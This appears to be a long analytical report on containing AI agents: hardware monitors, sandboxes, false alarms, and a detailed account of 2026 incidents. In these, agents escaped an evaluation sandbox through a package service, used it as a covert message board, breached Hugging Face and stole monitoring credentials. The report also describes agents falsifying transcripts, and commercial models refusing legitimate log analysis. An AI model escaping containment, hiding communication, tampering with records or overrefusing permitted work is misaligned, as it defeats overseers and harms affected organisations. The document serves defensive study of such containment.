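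Much of what an agent does never reaches the network. Deleting a failing test on the host's disk, for example, sends no packet and makes no request that Vault can check. Argus may record that a process opened the file, but it reads only the kernel's structures, not programs' data. It may also miss a very short process that starts and ends between two readings, whereas a kernel filter on the host checks each call as it happens. OpenShell's rules on the host are therefore still needed with Sentry in place.

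InfiniBand is a fast network that links servers during model training. Its traffic goes through separate ConnectX-9 cards and doesn't pass through BlueField-4 directly, according to WWT, a company that installs such systems. Argus can still report details about this traffic from the host's memory, but Tower can't read messages that don't pass through it. BlueField-4 can also manage the ConnectX-9 cards, which should let it restrict which machines they connect to.

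The card protects only machines that contain it. The developer's laptop in the earlier examples would have OpenShell but no Sentry. NVIDIA extends its architecture to desktop systems such as DGX Spark, but any of these without a BlueField-4 would have to rely on software. The card also can't stop an agent's jobs on rented servers or at a service it called before the quarantine. If the agent uses a model on its own machine, the card can't stall the agent by blocking its path to the model.

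### The card compared with a second confidential VM

*Airlock*'s second confidential VM is the closest alternative, because it also keeps the enforcement point out of an attacker's reach after the host falls.

| | Second confidential VM (*Airlock*) | Separate card (Sentry) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | The processor and its firmware | A separate chip with its own memory |
| Network | Makes every connection for the agent | Filters traffic as it leaves the machine |
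| Files | Serves the agent's whole file system | Checks remote files that the host reaches through the card |
| Activity inside the agent's machine | Only requests that cross the barrier | Process records in the host's memory |
| An attacker with control of the host | Can shut down both VMs | Can falsify the records the card reads |
| Published speed | Measurements on a development board | NVIDIA's claim of "milliseconds" |

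*Airlock* is stronger on files, because even the agent's system files come from the other VM. Sentry can detect suspicious programs before they make a request, and it can do this for every agent on the machine. It can also add protection to ordinary virtual machines and containers, while *Airlock* needs changes to the processor's firmware.

The two approaches are hard to combine fully. A confidential VM protects its private memory from devices as well as from the host, so Argus couldn't normally read the process records inside it. Some newer hardware lets a confidential VM admit a trusted device, but that means trusting the card with the memory the VM is meant to protect. Tower and Flow could still check traffic that leaves the VM.

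A monitor's usefulness also depends on who controls the card. In a rented server, the cloud provider normally does, so a customer who distrusts the provider gains little from a monitor on it. Confidential VMs are designed for such customers. A company that owns its servers can control the card itself and may care more about detecting an escaped agent.

### Designs from other vendors

Marvell's *Agentic AI at Scale* describes a security gateway for MCP servers that runs on the company's OCTEON DPU. The gateway decrypts incoming requests, checks the caller's access token and forwards the request to one of several MCP servers. It keeps each session on the same server because the servers store state from earlier calls. Since the security software runs on the DPU, the host's CPU runs only the tools.

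This arrangement resembles Tower, but it protects the tools from callers and doesn't confine the machine where the agent runs. An agent that escaped its sandbox could still contact any service that isn't behind the gateway. Marvell presents the arrangement as a conceptual view, so it is closer to a design than a finished product.

Akamai offers rival software for NVIDIA's BlueField card. Akamai's *Protecting AI Factories* describes using the card to run its network segmentation software, which divides a data center into zones and blocks traffic between them unless a rule allows it. This could stop a hijacked agent from moving to other servers. It also gives an operator a second supplier for the rules, though the hardware still comes from NVIDIA. Akamai also claims that segmentation prevents an agent from executing unauthorized commands, but this can be true only of commands that need the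 network.

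## What the breaches of 2026 show about detection and delay

In the agent breaches of 2026, people often took days or months to notice that an agent had crossed a boundary. Sometimes they noticed early and let the agents continue. The Hugging Face breach has the most detailed record because both Hugging Face and OpenAI published timelines.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, so containment depended on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's technical report from August, each run had its own container with no direct internet access. Agents could install software through Artifactory, an internally hosted package service that could reach the internet. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately.

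Both limits failed at the package service. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet and also used it to leave messages for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the resulting message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers, from the evaluation organization METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

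On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, presumably because they ran outside that machine. The agent then got out through the package service.

The table below measures time from Saturday, July 11, at 04:38 UTC, when the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers. The times come from OpenAI's report, except the fourth and the last, which come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own report of July 27.

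| Time since the first leak | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A server returns internal data, including credentials |
| 26 minutes | Agents share the credentials on the message board |
| 11.5 hours | Agents run commands on a server |
| 18 hours | Agents gain administrator access to internal clusters |
| 44 hours | Agents download private source code |
| 58 hours | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cut network access |

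If Hugging Face had isolated the servers and revoked the leaked credentials within an hour, it would probably have prevented most of what followed. A response within ten minutes might also have made the credentials useless before the agents shared them. Responding within a few milliseconds would have helped little more, because the first leak was over as soon as the server replied.

The attack on Hugging Face left plenty to detect. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the roughly 17,600 actions the company recorded failed. Several security tools produced signals, but according to noze, the system didn't raise their severity as it should have, and nobody connected them while the attack was spreading. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts security alerts eventually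 flagged the compromise. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's investigation was delayed when the commercial language models it first tried for analyzing the attack logs refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Forlini identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Using a model also mattered for revocation, because a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Staff who relied on that search would have left many working credentials in place.

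SANS, a security training company, says Hugging Face contained the breach before OpenAI made contact and rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

### Warnings at OpenAI

Hugging Face could cut the agents off from its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop them. OpenAI had received several warnings but didn't yet know that the agents were involved.

Agents in training runs first reached the internet through the package service on May 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team observed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who led the response to a later incident in July did not recognize the significance of these observations.

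On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a program scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the test and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the test could continue. Scanning a network can be a normal part of a hacking test, which may have made the alert easier to dismiss.

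The agents' activity crashed the package service late on July 4. This time responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the service with tighter rules and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

The July 5 response was a real quarantine, but OpenAI lifted it after blocking the known route to administrator access. The company did not yet know how much the agents had been communicating or how they had reached the internet.

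Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better detection would help only with the missed signs.

### From the alert to the shutdown

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

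At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents continued to take over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure:

- By 14:43, they had read 956 secrets from a cloud service that manages keys and passwords, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.
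- At 15:59, they gained full control of a host machine.
- At 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account on the package service.

An automatic quarantine could have prevented much of this without identifying the agents responsible, because isolating the package service and suspending its accounts would have removed their main route. The stolen monitoring credentials are another reason to keep the power to disable a monitor out of any system that an agent might take over.

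Stopping the runs didn't remove everything the agents had created. Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 on July 20, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. Early that day they also removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Agents from a different model had already regained administrator access on July 19 with key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. A quarantine that covered only the earlier agents would have missed this renewed access.

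On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI's network. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It also confirmed that OpenAI's package service appeared in Hugging Face's records. The two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident, a week after Hugging Face had cut the attackers off.

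The evidence for these times is uneven. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and had over a thousand transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or the later attack on its infrastructure, so the account of who noticed what at OpenAI comes mostly from OpenAI.

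Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but an investigator would need a log that the agents couldn't alter to determine whether they had tampered with the others.

### Three other incidents

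On June 18, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belonged to an outside organization, and the agents should not have been able to reach it. OpenAI discovered the access in August, possibly through its review that month of millions of past training and evaluation runs. It reported the access to the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after it happened. By August, the session responsible had probably ended, so there may have been no running agent to quarantine.

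Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, dating back to April, had let its models reach real systems. Anadolu Agency reported that the models had breached three organizations. The tests were presumably meant to confine the models to practice targets. A configuration error like this can defeat detection as well as prevention, because an enforcement point with the wrong rules will log a forbidden connection as permitted.

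On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run. OpenAI had described the incident publicly by September 25, so it noticed within five days, and possibly much sooner. This is more encouraging than the Medicare case, but without a detection time we can't tell whether the new monitoring worked as intended.

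### The delays compared

In the next table, "isolation" means the first action that cut the agents off from what they had reached. For the May and June incidents, this was taking the package service offline on July 5. For OpenAI's July incident, it was beginning to stop the test runs. A dash means the value can't be calculated from the dates.

| Boundary crossed | Who noticed | Crossing to notice | Notice to isolation |
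|---|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic's models reach real systems | Anthropic, by July 30 | Up to 4 months | — |
| May 26: OpenAI agents reach the internet | An OpenAI team, late May | A few days at most | 35–40 days |
| June 18: OpenAI agents access the Medicare portal | OpenAI, in August | 44–74 days | — |
| June 26: OpenAI agents take over the package service | OpenAI's monitoring tool, June 27 | About a day at most | 8 days |
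| July 8: OpenAI agents reach the internet again | OpenAI's monitoring tool, July 19 | 11.5 days | 5.6 hours |
| July 11: agents get into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face | Under 58 hours, including isolation | Included in the 58 hours |
| September 20: an OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | OpenAI, by September 25 | 5 days at most | — |

For the escape that began on July 8, instant isolation after the alert would have shortened the total delay by only about 2%. It would still have been worthwhile, because the agents did serious damage in the hours after the alert. But it couldn't have protected Hugging Face, whose servers the agents had entered eight days before the alert.

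A faster quarantine would have helped with the Medicare portal only if a monitor had detected the access while the agent was running. The same is probably true of Anthropic's tests if their configuration allowed the connections. A default rule against contacting any system outside the test could have stopped these agents without any detection, but someone would have had to configure it correctly.

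In late May and on June 27, people noticed the problem quickly but didn't stop the agents. Nobody used the off switch, so a faster one would have made no difference. An automatic shutdown might have helped if it had been set to trigger on what the team or the monitoring tool found. On June 27, it would have stopped that test two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. To prevent the July attack, OpenAI would also have had to keep similar tests off until it had closed the other routes out.

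The strongest case for fast isolation is therefore the afternoon of July 19, when a monitor had raised an alert and the agents were still gaining access. A shutdown within an hour would have come before the agents read the 956 secrets. An hour is far longer than the "millisecond-scale quarantine" NVIDIA advertises for Sentry and its BlueField cards. Milliseconds could still matter in a large data transfer, but none of these incidents shows that a delay of seconds caused the harm.

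### Could NVIDIA's platform have prevented the breach?

NVIDIA has said its platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. It might have, but only with a policy that covered much more than the agents' own connections.

OpenAI's agents already had no direct internet access. If OpenShell had simply allowed them to use the same package service, the supervisor would have approved their connections to it. The service would then have made the onward connections from another machine, where the agents' own policy didn't apply. To close this route, an operator would have needed several additional rules:

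1. The package service can connect only to a fixed list of registries, whatever an agent asks it to fetch.
2. Agents can download packages but can't write to the service or use its administrative functions.
3. Agents in separate tests don't share a cache where one can see traces of another's activity.
4. A separate enforcement point applies the limits on the service's traffic, so that an agent that takes over the service can't change them.

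OpenShell's supervisor could enforce much of the second rule because it can check the method of a web request. The first and fourth rules would need a control around the package service, such as another OpenShell sandbox or a BlueField card in the service's host. If the card had the right list of allowed sites, its hardware could drop connections to any other site, even if the agents controlled the host.

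Some evidence suggests that restricting requests alone wouldn't have been enough. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, it limited the kinds of request agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6, but agents had found another way by July 8. A narrow rule makes an attack harder, but an approved service may still have a flaw in a function that the rule has to allow.

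Sentry might also have detected the takeover of the package service if someone had installed it there. Monitoring only the agents' machines could have missed much of the attack. An alert would still have needed to trigger an automatic response, since OpenAI had a working alert on June 27 and continued the test.

Credential substitution could have helped Hugging Face if the servers that processed datasets had held placeholders instead of real keys. But those servers weren't AI agents, so a company that used NVIDIA's platform only for its agents would have left such servers exposed.

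NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a test in which agents try a similar attack against its platform. NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity* introduces its October post on Sentry by mentioning recent incidents in which agents bypassed security controls. Those incidents show a need for better containment, but not that Sentry would have stopped them. A convincing test would reproduce OpenAI's setup, including the shared package service, and finalize the policy before the testers chose their attacks.

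The chief executive of Coder offers a rival interpretation in a TechRadar commentary, calling the AI escape a red herring and arguing that correctly configured ordinary sandboxes would have been enough. Coder sells such products, so its chief executive has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as NVIDIA has in its own.

Much of the evidence supports the rival reading. A firewall around the package service could have enforced the same list of registries as a BlueField card. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for the service, and it wasn't running the monitors that read its models' reasoning on these tests. At Hugging Face, noze points to ordinary configuration errors, including a shared account that had administrator rights by mistake. Anthropic's incidents fit this reading even better, since Anthropic attributes them to misconfiguration.

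But "correctly configured" is easier to define after an attack. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. They also gained control of a virtual machine and later of a host, so a sandbox that depended on either would have failed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

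The dispute is partly about which failure to plan for. Ordinary network controls outside the agents' machines could have blocked the route to Hugging Face if they had also covered the package service. Separate hardware would have been more useful on July 19, when agents took over a host and moved through the systems connected to it.

### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI made its first containment changes on July 20. It blocked ExploitGym from running, required a microVM for every workload in the affected research environment, and initially denied those workloads all outbound traffic. It later removed the package service from that environment. Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads from the affected model family by July 23, but it found and stopped one more version on July 29.

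By late August, OpenAI was adding a second layer of network controls outside the sandbox, so that an agent that broke through the first would still face the second. It was also preventing workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits, which addresses the fourth rule above. It was adding sensors on host machines, decoys and automated attacks on its own defenses as well.

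OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning and actions of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and evaluation with tools. For its stronger Astra-class models, the requirement also covers ordinary use with tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left ample time to stop them, but the estimate may be too favorable because OpenAI made it after using what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior.

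The rules for responding to alerts may matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the teams must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the June 27 alert had counted as severe, the default under this rule would have been to stop the test.

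If each step took its full 30 minutes, the agents would have about an hour to act after the monitor flagged the activity. That delay would have been short enough to protect the secrets they read on July 19, but too long to stop agents from sharing Hugging Face's credentials, which took 26 minutes.

In August, OpenAI was still building tools to make shutdown more automatic. One would let responders halt every test of a certain type, or every run of a particular agent, across the company. Another would end an evaluation if the people paged didn't respond within a short time, so the system would fail closed. OpenAI's longer-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

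Anthropic reported on August 31 that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This broad pause gave the company time to examine its test environments without relying on monitors to catch the next error.

OpenAI also resorted to a broad pause after the September incident. According to the Press Trust of India, it stopped all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models.

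## The costs of false alarms, delay and added machinery

An automatic shutdown on June 27 would have stopped OpenAI's test two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. But on most days, the same automation would mainly stop agents that had done nothing wrong, because breaches are rare and agents take very many actions.

### A hundred wrongful quarantines a day

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes 10,000 actions a day. The monitor raises one false alarm per 100,000 actions, which would be very good. One real violation happens each day, and the monitor has a 90% chance of detecting it. If every alarm triggers a quarantine, the result is:

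```
actions per day         1,000 × 10,000         = 10,000,000
wrongful quarantines    10,000,000 / 100,000   = 100
justified quarantines   1 × 0.9                = 0.9
share justified         0.9 / (0.9 + 100)      = 0.9%
```

Even a monitor that never missed a violation would increase the share of justified quarantines to only 1%. For half of quarantines to be justified, the monitor could raise no more than one false alarm per 11 million actions.

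*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behavior, uses the general formula:

```
share justified = π × Se / (π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp))
```

Here π is the fraction of actions that are violations, Se is the fraction of violations the monitor detects, and 1 − Sp is the fraction of harmless actions it flags. When π is one in ten million, the harmless actions dominate the result. Axelsson (1999) concluded from this that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance (*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*).

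Security teams already deal with many false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

Test results can hide the problem, because test sets usually contain far more bad behavior than real work does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector of failed agent runs. At least 97% of its flags were right, but 87% of the runs in the test set had failed. If only 5% of runs failed, about a quarter of its flags would be right, and at 1%, about one in seventeen would be. The paper recommends setting the detector's threshold according to how many alerts staff can handle. If each of the 100 wrongful quarantines took half an hour to clear up, the company would need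 50 hours of staff time a day.

Current monitors also raise far more false alarms than the example assumes. Anthropic reports that the reviewer model in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. That is 400 times the rate in the example. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) asked three current models whether an agent had made a decision that its user should hear about. When given the raw records, the models wrongly answered yes for 22% to 88% of the harmless samples, depending on the model and the benchmark.

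### Cheaper responses and a second signal

A false alarm does much less harm if the response is mild. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per tool call, and if errors were independent, a session of 500 calls would have an 87% chance of at least one wrongful block. Auto mode would be impractical for long tasks if each block ended the session. It refuses only the one action, so the agent usually finds another way.

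A suspected boundary failure needs more than a refusal, but the first response can still be brief. The system could block the agent's network for 30 seconds while a second monitor examines the case, then either restore the connection or start a full quarantine. No data could leave over the network during those 30 seconds. At 100 false alarms a day, the agents would lose 50 minutes in total, compared with 50 hours if each false alarm led to a half-hour quarantine.

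The benefit of the second monitor depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it confirms 90% of real violations. The table shows what happens if it also confirms 1% or 50% of the first monitor's false alarms.

| What triggers a full quarantine | Wrongful per day | Justified per day | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first monitor alone | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Both monitors, with unrelated errors (1%) | 1 | 0.81 | 45% |
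| Both monitors, with shared errors (50%) | 50 | 0.81 | 1.6% |

Two monitors are likely to make the same errors when they depend on the same evidence or react to the same unusual task. For example, an unfamiliar build tool could trigger both a monitor that checks for expected programs and one that checks for normal behavior. A process record from the host and a packet record from the network card make a better pair, because an odd but harmless program may never contact an unapproved address.

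*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested monitors on agents that someone tried to recruit into leaking information. When the monitors were set to halt at most 5% of the runs where the agent refused to leak, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, while one monitor alone caught 10.

The same paper found that false alarms cluster. At a nominal rate of 5% per call, 69% of runs would have had at least one flag if errors were independent, but 59% did. Clustering means that fewer agents are stopped than the per-call rate suggests, but also that the same difficult job may be stopped repeatedly.

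A second look at the same evidence can reduce false alarms. Auto mode's reviewer has two stages, which receive the same input except for the final instruction. The quick first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of calls. The slower second stage reduces this to 0.4%, but the share of real overreach that gets through rises from 6.6% to 17%.

Wherever a quarantine requires two signals, the detection rate falls, from 90% to 81% in the table. An attacker can also prevent the quarantine by silencing either monitor. This is another reason to let a changed hash on the supervisor trigger a full quarantine by itself.

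People often provide the second signal, but they let many false alarms through. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security alerts, estimates that experienced analysts recognize 85–90% of real incidents and dismiss 70–80% of false ones. Even at the top of both ranges, analysts would confirm 20 of the 100 false alarms, and only about 4% of quarantines would be justified.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each got one clearly dangerous command among their routine approval requests. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. They had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects,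 and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, the decline suggests that staff who have to check a hundred false alarms for each real one may miss the real one.

### When to isolate automatically

An operator can decide which alarms should trigger isolation by comparing the expected harm with the expected cost. The rule is to isolate when

```
p × H > (1 − p) × C
```

where *p* is the probability that the breach is real, *H* is the harm that isolation would avoid, and *C* is the cost of interrupting an innocent agent. *H* has to be a net figure, because stopping the agent can also do damage when the breach is real. If the interruption costs the same in both cases, and *B* is the damage that isolation prevents, then *H* = *B* − *C* and the rule becomes

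```
p > C / B
```

Suppose wrongly quarantining a coding assistant that is working on the failing test costs $20 of a developer's time, and isolating it during a real breach prevents $10,000 of damage. The system should then isolate the assistant whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 20/10,000, or 0.2%. The first monitor's alarms are real 0.9% of the time, so the system should isolate on every one, even though more than 99 in 100 are false.

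That conclusion depends on isolating one agent. If the monitor can't identify the agent responsible and has to block a machine with 200 agents on it, the interruption costs $4,000 and the threshold rises to 40%. Tracing a process back to its agent is therefore worth considerable engineering effort.

Companies are giving agents more access to physical systems (Bosch, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI*). Suppose an agent adjusts the cooling of a chemical reactor. If hijacked, it could cause $1.2 million of damage, but stopping it abruptly ruins a batch worth $200,000. The threshold for isolating the agent is about a 17% probability that it has been hijacked, so the first monitor's alarm isn't enough. If a second, independent monitor also raises an alarm, the probability is 45%, and isolation is justified.

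Making stopping cheaper would be better. If a simple conventional controller can take over the cooling and hold the reactor at a safe temperature, the interruption might cost only $5,000. That would lower the threshold to 0.4%, so a single alarm would be enough again. The conventional controller has to take over before the system freezes the agent, because otherwise a valve may stay where the agent left it. The system can cut the agent's internet access immediately, because the cooling doesn't depend on it.

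The dollar figures are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses. *p* is also hard to estimate at a company that has never had a breach. The rule is still useful because, unlike a fixed weighting, it shows which figure the decision depends on. *SIR-Bench*, for example, gives the detection of real incidents nine times the weight of dismissing false ones, partly because a false alarm "causes no direct security harm". That is true when an analyst only has to read an alert, but not when the false alarm causes a reactor to lose its cooling.

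Delay affects the rule through *B*, which counts only the damage that isolation can still prevent. If the agent has already sent out the one valuable key, isolating the agent may achieve little, and the operator should revoke the key first. If a large transfer is under way, *B* falls as the transfer continues. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding to a signal, since responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

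### Failing open and failing closed

A protection can also be missing when work is about to start. A system that fails open starts the work without it, while one that fails closed does not start.

GitLab's sandbox for coding agents fails open by default. The agents run as jobs on a machine called a runner, inside a sandbox built with Anthropic's open-source tool SRT. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, SRT must be installed in the job's container image, and the job needs permission to create Linux namespaces. If either is missing, the job logs a warning and runs without enforcing the list of approved domains, so the agent can contact any destination the runner can reach.

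GitLab points out that a job whose sandbox failed to start can run normally and still be unprotected. A warning in the log of an unattended job may go unread for months, so an operator who keeps the fail-open default should at least have software count the warnings. Failing open also lets an attacker bypass the sandbox by preventing it from starting, without having to escape from it.

Since version 19.6, an administrator or the owner of a top-level group can choose to have jobs fail with an error if the sandbox can't start. The setting applies to every project below that level, and a project can't turn it off in its own configuration file.

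GitLab refuses the job unless it finds a working command named `srt`. But a project that uses its own container image or setup script also decides which program has that name, so GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation there. The check runs inside something the project controls, which violates Anderson's second requirement, that the mechanism be tamper-proof.

Refusal makes agents less available, as an incident in June 2026 showed. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes how a change to the default configuration conflicted with the sandbox's network proxy, which didn't support a type of connection the agents needed. New projects with default settings couldn't start any agent jobs on GitLab.com while the sandbox was active. The fail-open default didn't help, because the sandbox had started correctly and then blocked legitimate traffic. An administrator facing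 such an outage will be tempted to switch the sandbox off, so it helps to decide beforehand who may do that and for how long.

Failing closed is the better choice for the failing test, because refusing the job causes a delay and requires a repair to the container image, while running it unprotected may expose the source code and the job's access tokens. Where delays are more serious, GitLab suggests limiting the jobs' outgoing traffic with a firewall on the runner's host or a network rule in Kubernetes. The inner sandbox can then fail open while the outer limit stays in place. The reactor agent should also fail closed if the conventional controller is already running.

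### More code to trust

Each new protection is also a program that may contain flaws. Whether it helps on balance depends on what an attacker gains by breaking it.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance per year of finding a usable flaw in its sandbox, and a 20% chance of finding one in a second layer outside it. If the agent must break both, and the flaws are unrelated, its chance of escaping is 2%. But the second layer might hold keys or read data that the agent wrote, which creates a new route that bypasses the first layer. If that route has a 5% chance of a usable flaw, the total chance of escape is about 7%, still an improvement on 10%. If the new route has a 10% chance, the total is about 12%, and the operator would have been safer without the second layer.

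A firewall that can only drop packets is close to the first case. Strands Box, AWS's sandbox that applies rules about an agent's earlier actions, is closer to the second. Its interpreters process whatever commands the agent writes, and they can reach files that the agent can't open directly. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's account of the design, concedes in Help Net Security that "more code means more opportunity for bugs". AWS wrote the code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it with large amounts of malformed input. This should make flaws rarer, but nobody can say by how much.

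A company that needs rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions has a good reason to accept the extra code. If it only wants to confine the agent to a folder and keep it off the network, a plain kernel sandbox would be better.

Complicated rules are another drawback. Brooker acknowledges that policies in Dogwood, the language Strands Box uses, can look hard to read and write, but says coding agents already write them well. Someone still has to check those policies, and a mistake in one lets an agent through even if the code is perfect. GitLab says its own sandbox rules are easy to get wrong because one setting determines whether a project's list of approved domains is merged with the administrator's or ignored. It advises running a test job that tries the connections and prints the results.

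### The watchdog as a risk

Sentry can read the host's memory, decrypt the agents' traffic and block their access to the model, so its card is an attractive target. The agents in OpenAI's July incident obtained credentials for a monitoring tool.

An attacker with access to the system that manages the cards could use the off switch to quarantine every agent in a data center, and a faulty rule could do the same by accident. In July 2024, a defective update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows machines around the world, 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's count, according to OpenLogic. Like Sentry, the software had deep access to machines so that it could watch for intruders.

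If a single weak alarm is enough to isolate a coding assistant, an attacker can keep stopping agents by planting a harmless file that resembles an attack, perhaps without breaking in.

Operators can try new rules on a few machines first and limit how many agents the system may isolate without a person's approval. But a strict limit would have failed in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A 5% limit would have let the system isolate only 60 agents without approval. A more sensible rule would let the system block outside connections for any number of agents, but require approval before it freezes or kills more than a few.

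Dependence on one vendor adds to these risks. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports that Sentry is available only on Nvidia's own servers for now, while OpenShell runs on x86 and Arm processors. A company that moved to another maker's servers could keep its OpenShell policies but would lose Sentry. Nvidia's customers would also share any flaw. Kerravala says an earlier hole in Nvidia's container software became an industry-wide risk because nearly every AI workload runs on that code. If the card's software had a serious flaw, each operator would have to keep running an exposed monitor or disconnect it, which could cut the agents off from their model.

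Attestation addresses part of this problem because it would let an operator detect altered software on the card before giving the card any keys. NVIDIA says the card's activity records are attested too. But attestation can't reveal a flaw in the genuine software, and the operator still has to trust the company that built the chip.

A narrow interface would limit what an attacker can do to the card. Ideally the card would accept only a few simple commands from the host, and none that loosen a rule. Sentry's packet filter handles much simpler data than its gateway or its memory reader. An operator who wants the protection with the least added risk could use the packet filter alone, but would learn much less about what the agents are doing.

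Open-source parts let outsiders look for flaws. OpenShell is open source, and Sentry's gateway builds on Envoy and Open Policy Agent, which many other companies run and test. But public code helps only if someone competent examines it, and the card's hardware isn't open to the same inspection.

Separate administration requires no new technology. Different people should manage the agents and the card, and neither group should be able to change the other's rules. If one administrator's login could change both the sandbox policy on the host and the rules on the card, an attacker who stole it could remove both barriers, however well the hardware separated them. Stopping a whole data center should also take two people.
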